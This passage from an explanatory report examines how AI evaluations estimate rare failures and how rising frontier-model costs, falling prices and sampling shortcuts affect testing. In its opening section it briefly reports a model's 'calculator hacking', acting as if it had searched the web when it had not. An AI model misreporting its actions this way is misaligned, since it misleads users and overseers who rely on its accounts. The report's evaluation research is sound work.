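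The attempts also have to be a fair sample of the situations the agent will meet. 3,000 attempts at one task show how often the agent fails at that task but give little information about its failure rate on others. For a related reason, METR does not report the length of task that models complete 99% of the time. That estimate would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

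OpenAI tried to get a fair sample of real use by having an unreleased model write the next response in past ChatGPT conversations (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The study used the share of bad responses to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. On average, the predictions were off by a factor of 1.75, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2, mainly because the test setup differed from the live product.

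Looking for unknown kinds of misbehaviour takes even more data. After GPT-5.4's release, the same team searched about 700,000 real responses, which was enough to rule out new kinds more common than about 0.003%. That limit is about 20/*n* rather than 3/*n* because the researchers assumed that their automated search would detect a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million.

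### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

Direct sampling needs even more samples when an evaluator wants to estimate a rare failure rate rather than set an upper bound on it. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 may take about a million samples, which would contain only about ten failures. Several recent methods need far fewer samples.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change:

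*estimated rate = average over all samples of (1 if harmful, 0 if not) × (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)*

Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model and corrects for how much more likely that model is to give each answer than the original. A harmful answer that the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to give counts as a thousandth of a failure. One such method matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. It could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no failures about 95% of the time. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also uses importance sampling, and points out that even one-in-a-billion failures could be common with a billion users running agents.

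Angell and colleagues also showed why a single answer is weak evidence of safety. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests, its most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Measuring this requires a very accurate judge, because one that wrongly flagged 1 answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of requests.

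*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate rare failures without changing the model. In weighted ensemble sampling, the evaluator starts many responses, pauses them partway and makes extra copies of those that seem likely to fail. Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished responses look risky. The evaluator could continue 50 copies of the risky ones and 50 of the others, with each risky copy counting for 0.04% of the total and each of the others for 1.96%. The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the evaluator guesses poorly which responses are risky, but poor guesses make it less precise.

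These methods are of limited use to outside evaluators. Importance sampling needs the probabilities of the model's tokens, and the methods from Angell and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues rely on the model's internal activity, which companies rarely share for their leading models. The researchers tested the methods on text responses rather than agent runs with hundreds of steps. The methods also estimate the failure rate for one prompt at a time, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift that rate by several orders of magnitude.

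Forecasting is meant to account for prompts outside the test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability *p* that each test prompt would produce a bad response, even if it had not yet done so. They converted each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and examined the ten riskiest prompts. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. Extending the line forecasts the risk of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their tests on misuse.

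The forecast assumes that the straight line continues and that the test prompts resemble those in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can be badly wrong if users send a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test set lacks. On real prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest probability of a response beginning with an offensive word for all eleven models they tested. They propose training models to be easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. A developer could do this before release, but an outside evaluator has to test the model as it is.

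## Will falling prices make these evaluations cheap?

Falling prices will make today's evaluations cheap to repeat, but probably won't make it cheap to test the newest models at the limit of their abilities. The lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls roughly 5- to 13-fold each year, while the cost of running the best available model on a given benchmark has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year. An evaluator who has to test each new model when it comes out mostly pays this rising cost.

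### The cost of a fixed score

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, with any model, effort setting and token budget. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year.

How fast the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on the subject and on how recently a model first reached that score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost falls 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls at a rate of 66% per quarter, equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls at 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. One possible reason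 for the slowdown is that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up.

Roodman and Bye give the example of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, this cost 30 cents per question with a model they call o3, though the release date suggests it was o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 per question, which would have cut the bill for 1,000 questions from $300 to 40 cents. This example is unusually favourable, because the price fell 725-fold, while the average rate would have produced a fall of about 47-fold over 18 months.

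Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, used a different method and found a somewhat slower decline, of about 5- to 10-fold a year. They took the number of tokens that models had used in Epoch AI's tests and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, for the period from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

*log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time*

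where logit(score) is log(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The value of *c* gives the yearly change in cost for a fixed score.

The main estimates include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on AIME-style competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for the software problems of SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but it was based on only 13 data points, and its interval of 0.7 to 32 includes values below 1, which would mean that costs had risen.

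SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark in either study that resembles the long agent tasks that now cost the most to run. The evidence for the rapid decline is therefore strongest for tests with short questions, which were already the cheapest to run.

Both estimates are lower than most of the range in an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which found that the price of a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, including 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI used the price per token, which doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Gundlach and colleagues say their figure is lower partly for this reason, and partly because they covered a later period and many more models per benchmark.

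### Why list prices have fallen less

The price per token has fallen much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given model fell by about 7% a year. The price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with estimates ranging from 29% to 59% depending on the statistical method. The average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year.

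These figures are consistent because developers usually sell a more capable model at close to the old one's price, rather than cutting the price of the old one. The declines came in steps as new models arrived, and two months accounted for half of the total. There was no decline in the first seven months of 2026.

| Source | What stays the same | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Benchmark score, reached the cheapest way | Since 2023 | 13-fold fall in cost |
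| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, among cost-efficient models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold fall in cost |
| Zhu | Capability, among all priced models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% fall in price per token |
| Zhu | The model itself | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% fall in price per token |

Zhu's 40% and Roodman's 13-fold fall can both be right because they measure different things. Zhu's figure is for the price per token across the whole market, so it leaves out any saving from using fewer tokens, while Roodman follows the cheapest option. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts all came from the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set Roodman's lowest costs.

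Using fewer tokens can save a lot of money. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million in December. The token count fell more than eightfold, but the cost fell only about threefold because the newer model cost more per token.

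A model with a lower list price can cost more to run. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash cost 38% more than GPT-5.4 across the 12 tasks tested, although its list price was 80% lower.

The last row of the table is often the relevant one for an evaluator. A company that wants 75% on a science test can switch to whichever model achieves it at the lowest price, but a reviewer who has to find out what Claude Fable 5.2 can do must run that model, and its developer may never lower the price. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing the price of a proprietary model after release.

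### The cost of testing the newest model

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of their three benchmarks. That cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year, although the questions stayed the same. They attribute the rise to larger models and longer reasoning. Each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the rate.

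The cost of achieving a record score can rise while the cost of achieving a fixed score falls. In an example from the paper, the price of inference falls tenfold, but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. Averaged over all models, including weaker ones, the cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat and the cost of running GPQA Diamond rose.

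The cost of running the Intelligence Index rose from $2,767 for o1 in early 2025 to an estimated $22,000 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about threefold per year. From o1 to GPT-6 Astra, which cost about $4,800, the rise was about 1.4-fold per year. Artificial Analysis added longer tasks over this period, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the models.

Higher spending may also account for some of the progress in scores. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose about half as fast once they adjusted for cost. That result depends on which models they included, since the adjustment made no difference to the trend among the seven record-setting models. The adjustment also had a much smaller effect on the other two benchmarks.

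### Longer tasks need more tokens

The discussion so far has been about a fixed set of questions. But as models improve, evaluators replace easy tasks with longer ones, which take more tokens.

AISI measured this relationship on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, it took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it and compared that number with the time a skilled person would take. The result was a power law:

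*tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0*

A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if *a* is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if *a* is 0.7.

AISI's examples suggest a much steeper rise. It says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. A 40-hour week contains 2,400 minutes, so even if *a* were 1, thousands of tokens would grow only to millions or tens of millions. To reach billions, *a* would have to be about 1.8.

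The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, suggests that AISI's example of a week-long task is out of line with the other two. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If tokens grew in proportion to time, a one-minute task would take 25,000 tokens, a one-hour task 1.5 million and a 40-hour task 60 million. The first two figures are close to AISI's examples, but the third is far below the billion it gives for a week.

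The figure of billions may describe typical attempts rather than the cheapest ones, or agents may become less efficient on very long tasks because they re-read a growing history. The fitted exponent could also be too low, because tasks that no agent solved within the token limit are missing from the data.

The power law makes it possible to estimate how the cost of an attempt will change. AISI found that time horizons on its cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months, which is a 5.9-fold increase per year. If evaluators keep testing models on tasks at their time horizon, then

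*yearly growth in tokens per attempt = 2^(12a / doubling time in months)*

If *a* is between 0.7 and 1.0, tokens per attempt grow by a factor of 3.5 to 5.9 a year. The price per token would have to fall by 71% to 83% a year to keep the cost of an attempt constant.

This estimate assumes that the power law holds for longer tasks than AISI measured and that newer models need about as many tokens for a given task as older ones. The second assumption is only partly right, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models were more efficient on some benchmarks. The price per token is also an average over new input, cached input and output, so it can change with the mix even if list prices don't.

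The growth rate is sensitive to the inputs. For example, it is much higher with the steeper trend AISI found when it raised the token cap.

| Doubling time | Exponent *a* | Growth in tokens per attempt, per year | Yearly fall in price per token needed to keep cost level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 0.7 | 3.5-fold | 71% |
| 4.7 months | 1.0 | 5.9-fold | 83% |
| 2.9 months (60% steeper trend) | 0.7 | about 7-fold | 86% |
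| 2.9 months (60% steeper trend) | 1.0 | about 17-fold | 94% |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 (implied by AISI's examples) | about 24-fold | 96% |

Prices for leading models have not fallen nearly this fast. o1's output cost $60 per million tokens in early 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra's cost $40 in November 2026, a fall of one third in almost two years. Even if prices fell at Zhu's rate of 40% a year, the cost of an attempt would still rise 2.1- to 3.5-fold.

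Better hardware alone won't stop evaluation costs from rising. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If providers passed the whole improvement on to customers, the price per token would fall by about a third each year, but the cost of an attempt would still rise 2.3- to 3.9-fold.

Software could in principle make up most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance about threefold a year. Combined with the hardware gains, the reduction would be about 4.5-fold a year, within the range of 3.5 to 5.9. But developers have mostly used such gains to offer more capable models at similar prices, so evaluators testing those models save little.

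### The dispute over agent costs

People also disagree about whether AI agents are becoming more expensive relative to the people who could do the same work. Both sides use METR's evaluation data, and even the more optimistic side's figures imply that evaluations at the time horizon will cost more.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked how the "hourly" cost of agents was changing. He defined this as the cost of attempting a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need. He couldn't use METR's total spending, because METR often lets models run long after their performance has levelled off. Instead, he used a METR chart showing how the time horizon grew with the budget for each task.

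For each model, Ord found the point with the lowest hourly cost, which he called the "sweet spot". The cost at that point ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs were far higher on the longest tasks a model could handle. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost per task rose from about $10 to $240. o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours.

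Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considered moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He cautioned that the sample was small, that he hadn't plotted cost against release date, and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of o1, which may have made them look several times too expensive.

A reply to Ord reexamined METR's data on individual attempts and reached the opposite conclusion. Near each model's 50% time horizon, successful attempts by current frontier models cost about 3% of what a person would cost, and that share showed no upward trend across successive models. Limiting spending to 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth of time horizons, which still doubled about every three months.

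The reply also identifies a problem with Ord's calculation. A model's time horizon depends partly on its successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, so the budget for each task must be large enough to cover those tasks. Ord calculated the hourly cost by dividing that budget by the shorter horizon. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method implies more than $10. Across several models, the method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median for successful attempts.

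The 3% figure may be too low, because models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failed attempts made little difference for most models but raised the cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3. The reply has better evidence on the narrow question of whether agents are becoming less competitive with people, because it uses more models and the cost of actual attempts.

Ord's figures are still useful to evaluators because they are closer to the spending limit a test needs. An evaluator has to fund attempts that run long enough to include the rare, expensive successes, and pay for the failures too. A user, by contrast, can set a low limit and give up on tasks that exceed it.

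A constant share of human cost also means longer tasks cost more to attempt. At 3% of $120 an hour, an attempt at a one-hour task costs $3.60 and an attempt at a 40-hour task costs $144. If time horizons grow 5.9-fold a year and the share stays the same, the cost of an attempt at a task as long as the horizon grows 5.9-fold too. This growth rate matches the upper end of the estimate from AISI's power law, although it comes from different data and already includes changes in token prices.

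Redwood Research suggests reserving the term "inference scaling" for cases where an agent's cost rises as a fraction of the human cost. Spending ten times as much on a task ten times as long wouldn't count, because the agent is just doing more work. Only a rising fraction would bring AI closer to costing more than hiring a person. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from longer tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its graphs illustrate the idea but don't test it, because they use made-up data. The distinction matters a great deal for whether agents are worth using, but both kinds of growth make evaluations more expensive.

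Epoch AI made a different objection, that high costs don't last. Ord had looked only at models that were the best available at release, which leaves out how quickly cheaper models catch up. If having an AI rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 at first, a tenfold yearly fall would bring that to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI acknowledged that the decline could slow, because there may be a size below which models can't be good general agents. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline, since small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

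### Comparing agents and people at the same budget

If scores keep rising with spending, neither a score at one budget nor the cost of one score fully describes a model. In July 2026, METR introduced a measure that uses the whole curve. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same amount of money:

*expenditure horizon = the largest x for which agent's score(x) ≥ human's score(x)*

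Suppose an agent and an engineer each try to make a program run faster. The agent does better when each has $500, they do equally well at $2,000, and the engineer does better with any larger budget. The budget at which they do equally well, $2,000, is the agent's expenditure horizon. METR expects this pattern on most current tasks, because agents make fast progress at first and then gain less from further spending than people do.

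The measure has no finite value if the agent wins at every budget, and it is unstable if the two curves are nearly parallel where they cross. The curves are also hard to measure. An agent told it has a week may work differently from one told it has a day, so cutting a long attempt short doesn't necessarily show what the agent would have done with a smaller budget. The spending should also include the cost of any experiments the agent runs.

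Lower token prices wouldn't necessarily make this measurement cheaper. To find the crossing point, an evaluator has to pay for both the agent's and the human's work up to that budget. If cheaper tokens let the agent do more with each dollar, the crossing point moves to a larger budget and takes more money to find.

### What an expensive test shows early

Cottier (2025) argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that waiting for prices to fall would defeat the purpose of the tests, though it would be the simplest way to save money. A capability that is expensive when a model first shows it soon becomes cheap enough for many people to use. Evaluators who wait may not discover the capability until it is already widespread, so paying the higher price can give them advance warning. Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a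 year.

Cottier relied on the earlier estimate of a 9- to 900-fold yearly decline, but the argument also works with the lower estimates. The $2,600 MirrorCode attempt would cost $200 a year later if prices for the same result fell 13-fold, or $520 if they fell fivefold. In one actual case, the o3 preview's best score on ARC-AGI-1 cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, and 18 months later Claude Opus 4.8 beat that score for less than a dollar per puzzle.

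The same rates give a rough idea of how much warning an expensive test provides. If an evaluator can spend several times as much per task as an ordinary user, then

*warning time in years = log(evaluator's budget / user's budget) / log(yearly fall in cost)*

An evaluator with ten times the user's budget gets about 17 months of warning if costs fall fivefold a year and 11 months if they fall 13-fold. At the 75-fold rate that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached scores, the warning shrinks to about six months, which leaves less time to respond to what a test finds.

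These figures depend on long agent tasks getting cheaper as quickly as short questions, which can't be confirmed from the SWE-bench Verified data. If they get cheaper more slowly, ordinary users will wait longer before they can afford the capability, but this won't delay a company or criminal group that can already pay $2,600 per attempt.

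## Which ways of cutting the cost work?

Evaluators with limited money have to make expensive tests cheaper, because waiting for prices to fall would waste the early warning those tests give. Caching saves money without affecting the result. Reading the scores for small budgets from the log of one long run usually does too. Using fewer tasks works very well for ranking models on question-and-answer benchmarks, but much less well for agents or for measuring the most a new model can do. Attempts to predict the outcome of a long agent run from its first few percent have so far failed.

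### Fewer tasks

Designers of exams such as the SAT use item response theory to work out how much each question reveals about a test-taker. The theory gives each test-taker an ability, *θ*, and each question a difficulty, *β*, along with a value *α* for how strongly the result depends on ability. Then

*chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(β − αθ))*

If *α* is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. Real applications usually give each model several ability scores, since a model can be good at law and bad at algebra.

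Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used the theory in *tinyBenchmarks* to cut MMLU from about 14,000 multiple-choice questions to 100. They estimated each question's properties from the results of about 300 models that had already taken the whole test. They then sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar properties and picked one from each. A new model answers only those 100 questions. Its answers give an estimate of its abilities, which the formula uses to predict how it would have done on the rest. The final score combines that prediction with the model's average result on the 100 questions, weighted by group size. This score was within 2 points of the full score on average and almost never more than 4 points off.

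Random sampling could have achieved most of that 140-fold saving without the theory, because MMLU has many more questions than are needed to estimate a model's score. For a model that scores 70%, the estimate from 100 random questions would be off by about 3.7 points on average, and the estimate from 330 would be off by 2. Random sampling could have made the test about 40 times smaller, and choosing the questions carefully made it about three times smaller than that.

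*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares random samples with more elaborate methods on 44 text benchmarks and 10 agent benchmarks. The table shows the average error in points.

| Share of tasks kept | Text, random | Text, tinyBenchmarks | Text, BestRand | Agents, random | Agents, tinyBenchmarks | Agents, BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 11.9 |
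| 10% | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Random samples of questions did about as well as tinyBenchmarks on average, but a few gave very inaccurate estimates. Models with similar designs and training data tend to fail the same questions, so a sample that is too easy raises all their scores, and testing more models doesn't cancel the error. Ling and colleagues propose BestRand, which draws many random samples and uses a few cheap models to find one of typical difficulty.

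Errors were larger on agent benchmarks, probably because these have fewer tasks. A tenth of MMLU is 1,400 questions, but a tenth of a 50-task agent benchmark is five.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes testing agents only on tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70% among earlier agents. In the simplest version of item response theory, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of success. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and less than 0.05 when *p* is 5%, so a task that almost every agent fails does little to distinguish between them.

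On seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. If all tasks cost the same, this cuts the cost of a run by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* rounds this to a 2- to 3.5-fold saving, compared with 100- to 200-fold on static benchmarks, where a model answers each question once without tools. For the six benchmarks with cost data, the median costs per agent total about $720, of which the rule would save about $450.

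The rankings stayed accurate even for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, where the best selection method for each benchmark put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable. They explained 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest test but only 65% with an unfamiliar scaffold. On one web-browsing benchmark, they were worse than assuming that every agent would get the average score.

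A shortened test can also miss new capabilities, which are what a safety evaluator most wants to find. Suppose a benchmark has 20 easy tasks, 40 medium ones and 40 hard ones. Two new models both solve all the easy tasks and 32 of the medium ones, but one also solves 15 hard tasks that no earlier model could do. That model scores 67% on the full benchmark and the other scores 52%, but on a shortened test with only the medium tasks, both score 80%. Ndzomga recommends a full run after any large jump in capability, but an evaluator may need that full run to discover the jump.

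Using fewer questions also makes rare failures harder to rule out. If a model gets through 14,000 questions without a certain kind of failure, the evaluator can rule out a failure rate above about 0.02%. With 100 questions, the evaluator can only rule out a rate above 3%. Item response theory doesn't solve this, because it predicts the model's answers to the skipped questions from the results of earlier models, which may never have failed in the same way.

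Someone also has to pay for full runs before anyone can choose the tasks. Ndzomga recommends full runs of at least five to ten agents, and closer to 15 for stable results. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a full run costs a median of $163 and the shorter test saves about $95. An evaluator who ran ten agents only to choose the tasks would have to test another 18 on the shorter test to recover the cost. More sophisticated methods also need earlier results. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) reduced the errors of several existing methods with a better prediction step, but its own way of choosing questions worked poorly with data from very few models.

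### Staged testing

A second way to save money is to give every model a cheap test and run the expensive one only when it could change the conclusion. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of this called Flash-HELM for HELM, a broad set of language tests that could cost more than $10,000 per model. Flash-HELM starts with a few questions and adds more only for models that seem likely to rank near the top. It used up to 200 times less computation and changed the ranking only slightly.

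The saving was so large partly because the full test was poor at separating similar models. Models ranked next to each other often swapped places when Perlitz and colleagues redrew the questions, even when the new sample was as large as the full test. They also found that removing whole datasets did much more damage than removing questions from each one.

For a safety evaluator, the expensive test is most useful when a model is close to a threshold, such as the score at which a developer has promised to add safeguards. The average cost is then

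*cost per model = cost of the cheap test + share of models near the threshold × cost of the full test*

If every model takes a cheap test costing $500, and the one in five that score near the threshold also take the full test costing $10,000, the average cost is $2,500 per model. With 100 tasks in the cheap test, the standard error is up to 5 percentage points, so "near" might mean within 10 points.

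The cheap test can wrongly clear a model if it saves money with a low cap on tokens. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the threshold were 25%, an evaluator using the smaller budget would see a score 20 points below it and clear the model. A high score at a small budget is safer to act on because, if the evaluator counts the best result so far, a larger budget can add successes but not remove them. The first stage should therefore save money by running fewer tasks at the full budget. If it has to use a small budget, a low score shouldn't be enough to clear a model.

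### Choosing the cap

One long attempt shows what would have happened at every smaller cap, as long as the log records when the agent succeeded. Suppose an agent tries five tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens each. It solves the first three after 3, 4 and 5 million tokens and the fourth after 40 million, and it never solves the fifth. At a price of $0.60 per million tokens, a little under the rate estimated earlier for a mostly cached run, the same five attempts give these results:

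| Cap per attempt (tokens) | Tasks solved | Tokens used | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1 of 5 | 15 million | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| 5 million | 3 of 5 | 22 million | $13.20 | $4.40 |
| 10 million | 3 of 5 | 32 million | $19.20 | $6.40 |
| 20 million | 3 of 5 | 52 million | $31.20 | $10.40 |
| 50 million | 4 of 5 | 102 million | $61.20 | $15.30 |

The evaluator pays $61.20 for the whole table. Running the agent separately at each cap would cost $133.80.

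Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) did this in *Beyond Success Rate* with Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges. DeepSeek v4 Flash tried each challenge three times, with a cap of $2.10 per attempt, and succeeded in 86.4% of attempts. Applying a cap of $0.80 to the same logs lowered the success rate to 76.1%. They report a cost per solved challenge of $1.45 under the higher cap and $1.03 under the lower one, but they seem to have divided the cost of all three rounds of attempts by the average number of challenges solved in one round. Dividing by the total number of successes gives about $0.48 and $0.34 per success. The extra successes under the higher cap cost about $1.50 each.

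*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) also tested models on Cybench but got a different result. It simulated smaller caps from runs of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens and found that the larger budget made almost no difference for one of its models, so the right cap depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

This method stops working if the agent is told its budget and plans around it. An agent with 50 million tokens might spend the first 6 million studying a program before it tries anything. If the evaluator cut the log at 5 million, that run would count as a failure, although the same agent might have tried the obvious approach immediately and succeeded if it had been told it had only 5 million. Evaluating such an agent would require separate runs for each budget. Kassianik and colleagues avoided the problem by not telling their agents about the cap.

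The last column of the example follows the pattern that AISI and Irregular found for cost per success on difficult cyber tasks. Irregular proposed this figure as a measure of whether an attack makes economic sense. It is very high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as successes arrive, then rises again as more of the money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. The best stopping point varies between tasks. With a limit of 1,000 steps, Irregular's average cost per attempt ranged from less than $1 on easier challenges to almost $100 on a few of the hardest.

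AISI suggests using the lowest point of this curve to choose a cap without overspending. That is good advice for a user, or for an attacker with many possible targets, but it can mislead an evaluator who needs to know what the model can do. In the example, the lowest point is at 5 million tokens, where the agent has solved only three of the four tasks it could solve.

AISI's later idea of a "minimum informative budget" suits evaluators better. AISI is still working out the definition, but it plans to check whether the set of tasks a model can solve stops growing as the budget rises. This check can still fail on a small set of tasks. The agent in the example gains nothing between 5 and 20 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 20 million would wrongly conclude that 5 million was enough. Finding the minimum requires paying for some attempts that go well past it, and repeating this for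 new models, which tend to gain more from large budgets.

### Forecasting an expensive result from a cheap one

Evaluators could save much more if they could stop early and extrapolate. In March 2026, AISI called for methods of doing this. In July it was developing some but still listed the question as open.

The simplest forecast extends the capability curve as a straight line, but this can't hold forever because a score can't exceed 100%. Success on AISI's cyber tasks rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget. In the long sessions run by Liu and colleagues, however, gains slowed, so a line drawn through the steep part would have overestimated the later results.

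*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether the first 5% to 20% of an individual research agent's run could be used to forecast its later progress. The forecasters were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and LC-PFN, a network that specialises in extending learning curves. On 47 tasks from eight public sources, none of them did better than assuming the agent would make no further progress. An agent's best score tends to rise in steps separated by long flat stretches, and the language models often predicted gains that did not occur.

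The forecasts were more useful when the models received several runs of the same task together. The forecasts then partly identified which tasks had the most room for improvement, and did so better as the number of runs rose from two to eight. This could help an evaluator decide which tasks to spend more on, but it doesn't give the final score.

Successes that come only late in a run are especially hard to predict. With pass-or-fail scoring, an attempt that succeeds after 40 million tokens has the same score at 10 million as one that never succeeds. Results from older models are a poor guide, because newer models often make better use of a large budget. Partial credit should help, as in AISI's simulated network attack, where an evaluator can see how many of the 32 steps the agent has completed.

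An evaluator can instead run a random sample of tasks at the full budget. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks took more than 10 million tokens to solve. At that rate, the evaluator would need to sample 36 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and many more to measure how common such tasks are.

Forecasting is easier when the larger budget is used for more independent attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) predicts the share of problems a model would solve at least once in up to 1,000 attempts, using far fewer attempts per problem. The average success rate isn't enough for this, because the same average can come from very different mixes of easy and hard problems.

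They therefore estimated how the success rates were spread across problems. They assumed that the rates follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, *a* and *b*, and found the values that best explain the observed successes and failures. The forecast is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ over that distribution, where *p* is the success rate on a problem and *k* is the number of attempts. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 9, the average success rate is 10% and the model should solve 92% of problems within 100 attempts. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.9, the average is still 10%, but the model should solve only 41%.

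The method also makes more of its attempts on the hardest problems, because they matter most at large *k*. Kazdan and colleagues checked the forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem. The forecasts were at least as accurate as those from older methods in every comparison. The method assumes that each attempt starts from scratch with the same chance of success, so it can't predict what an agent will achieve by building on its own work.

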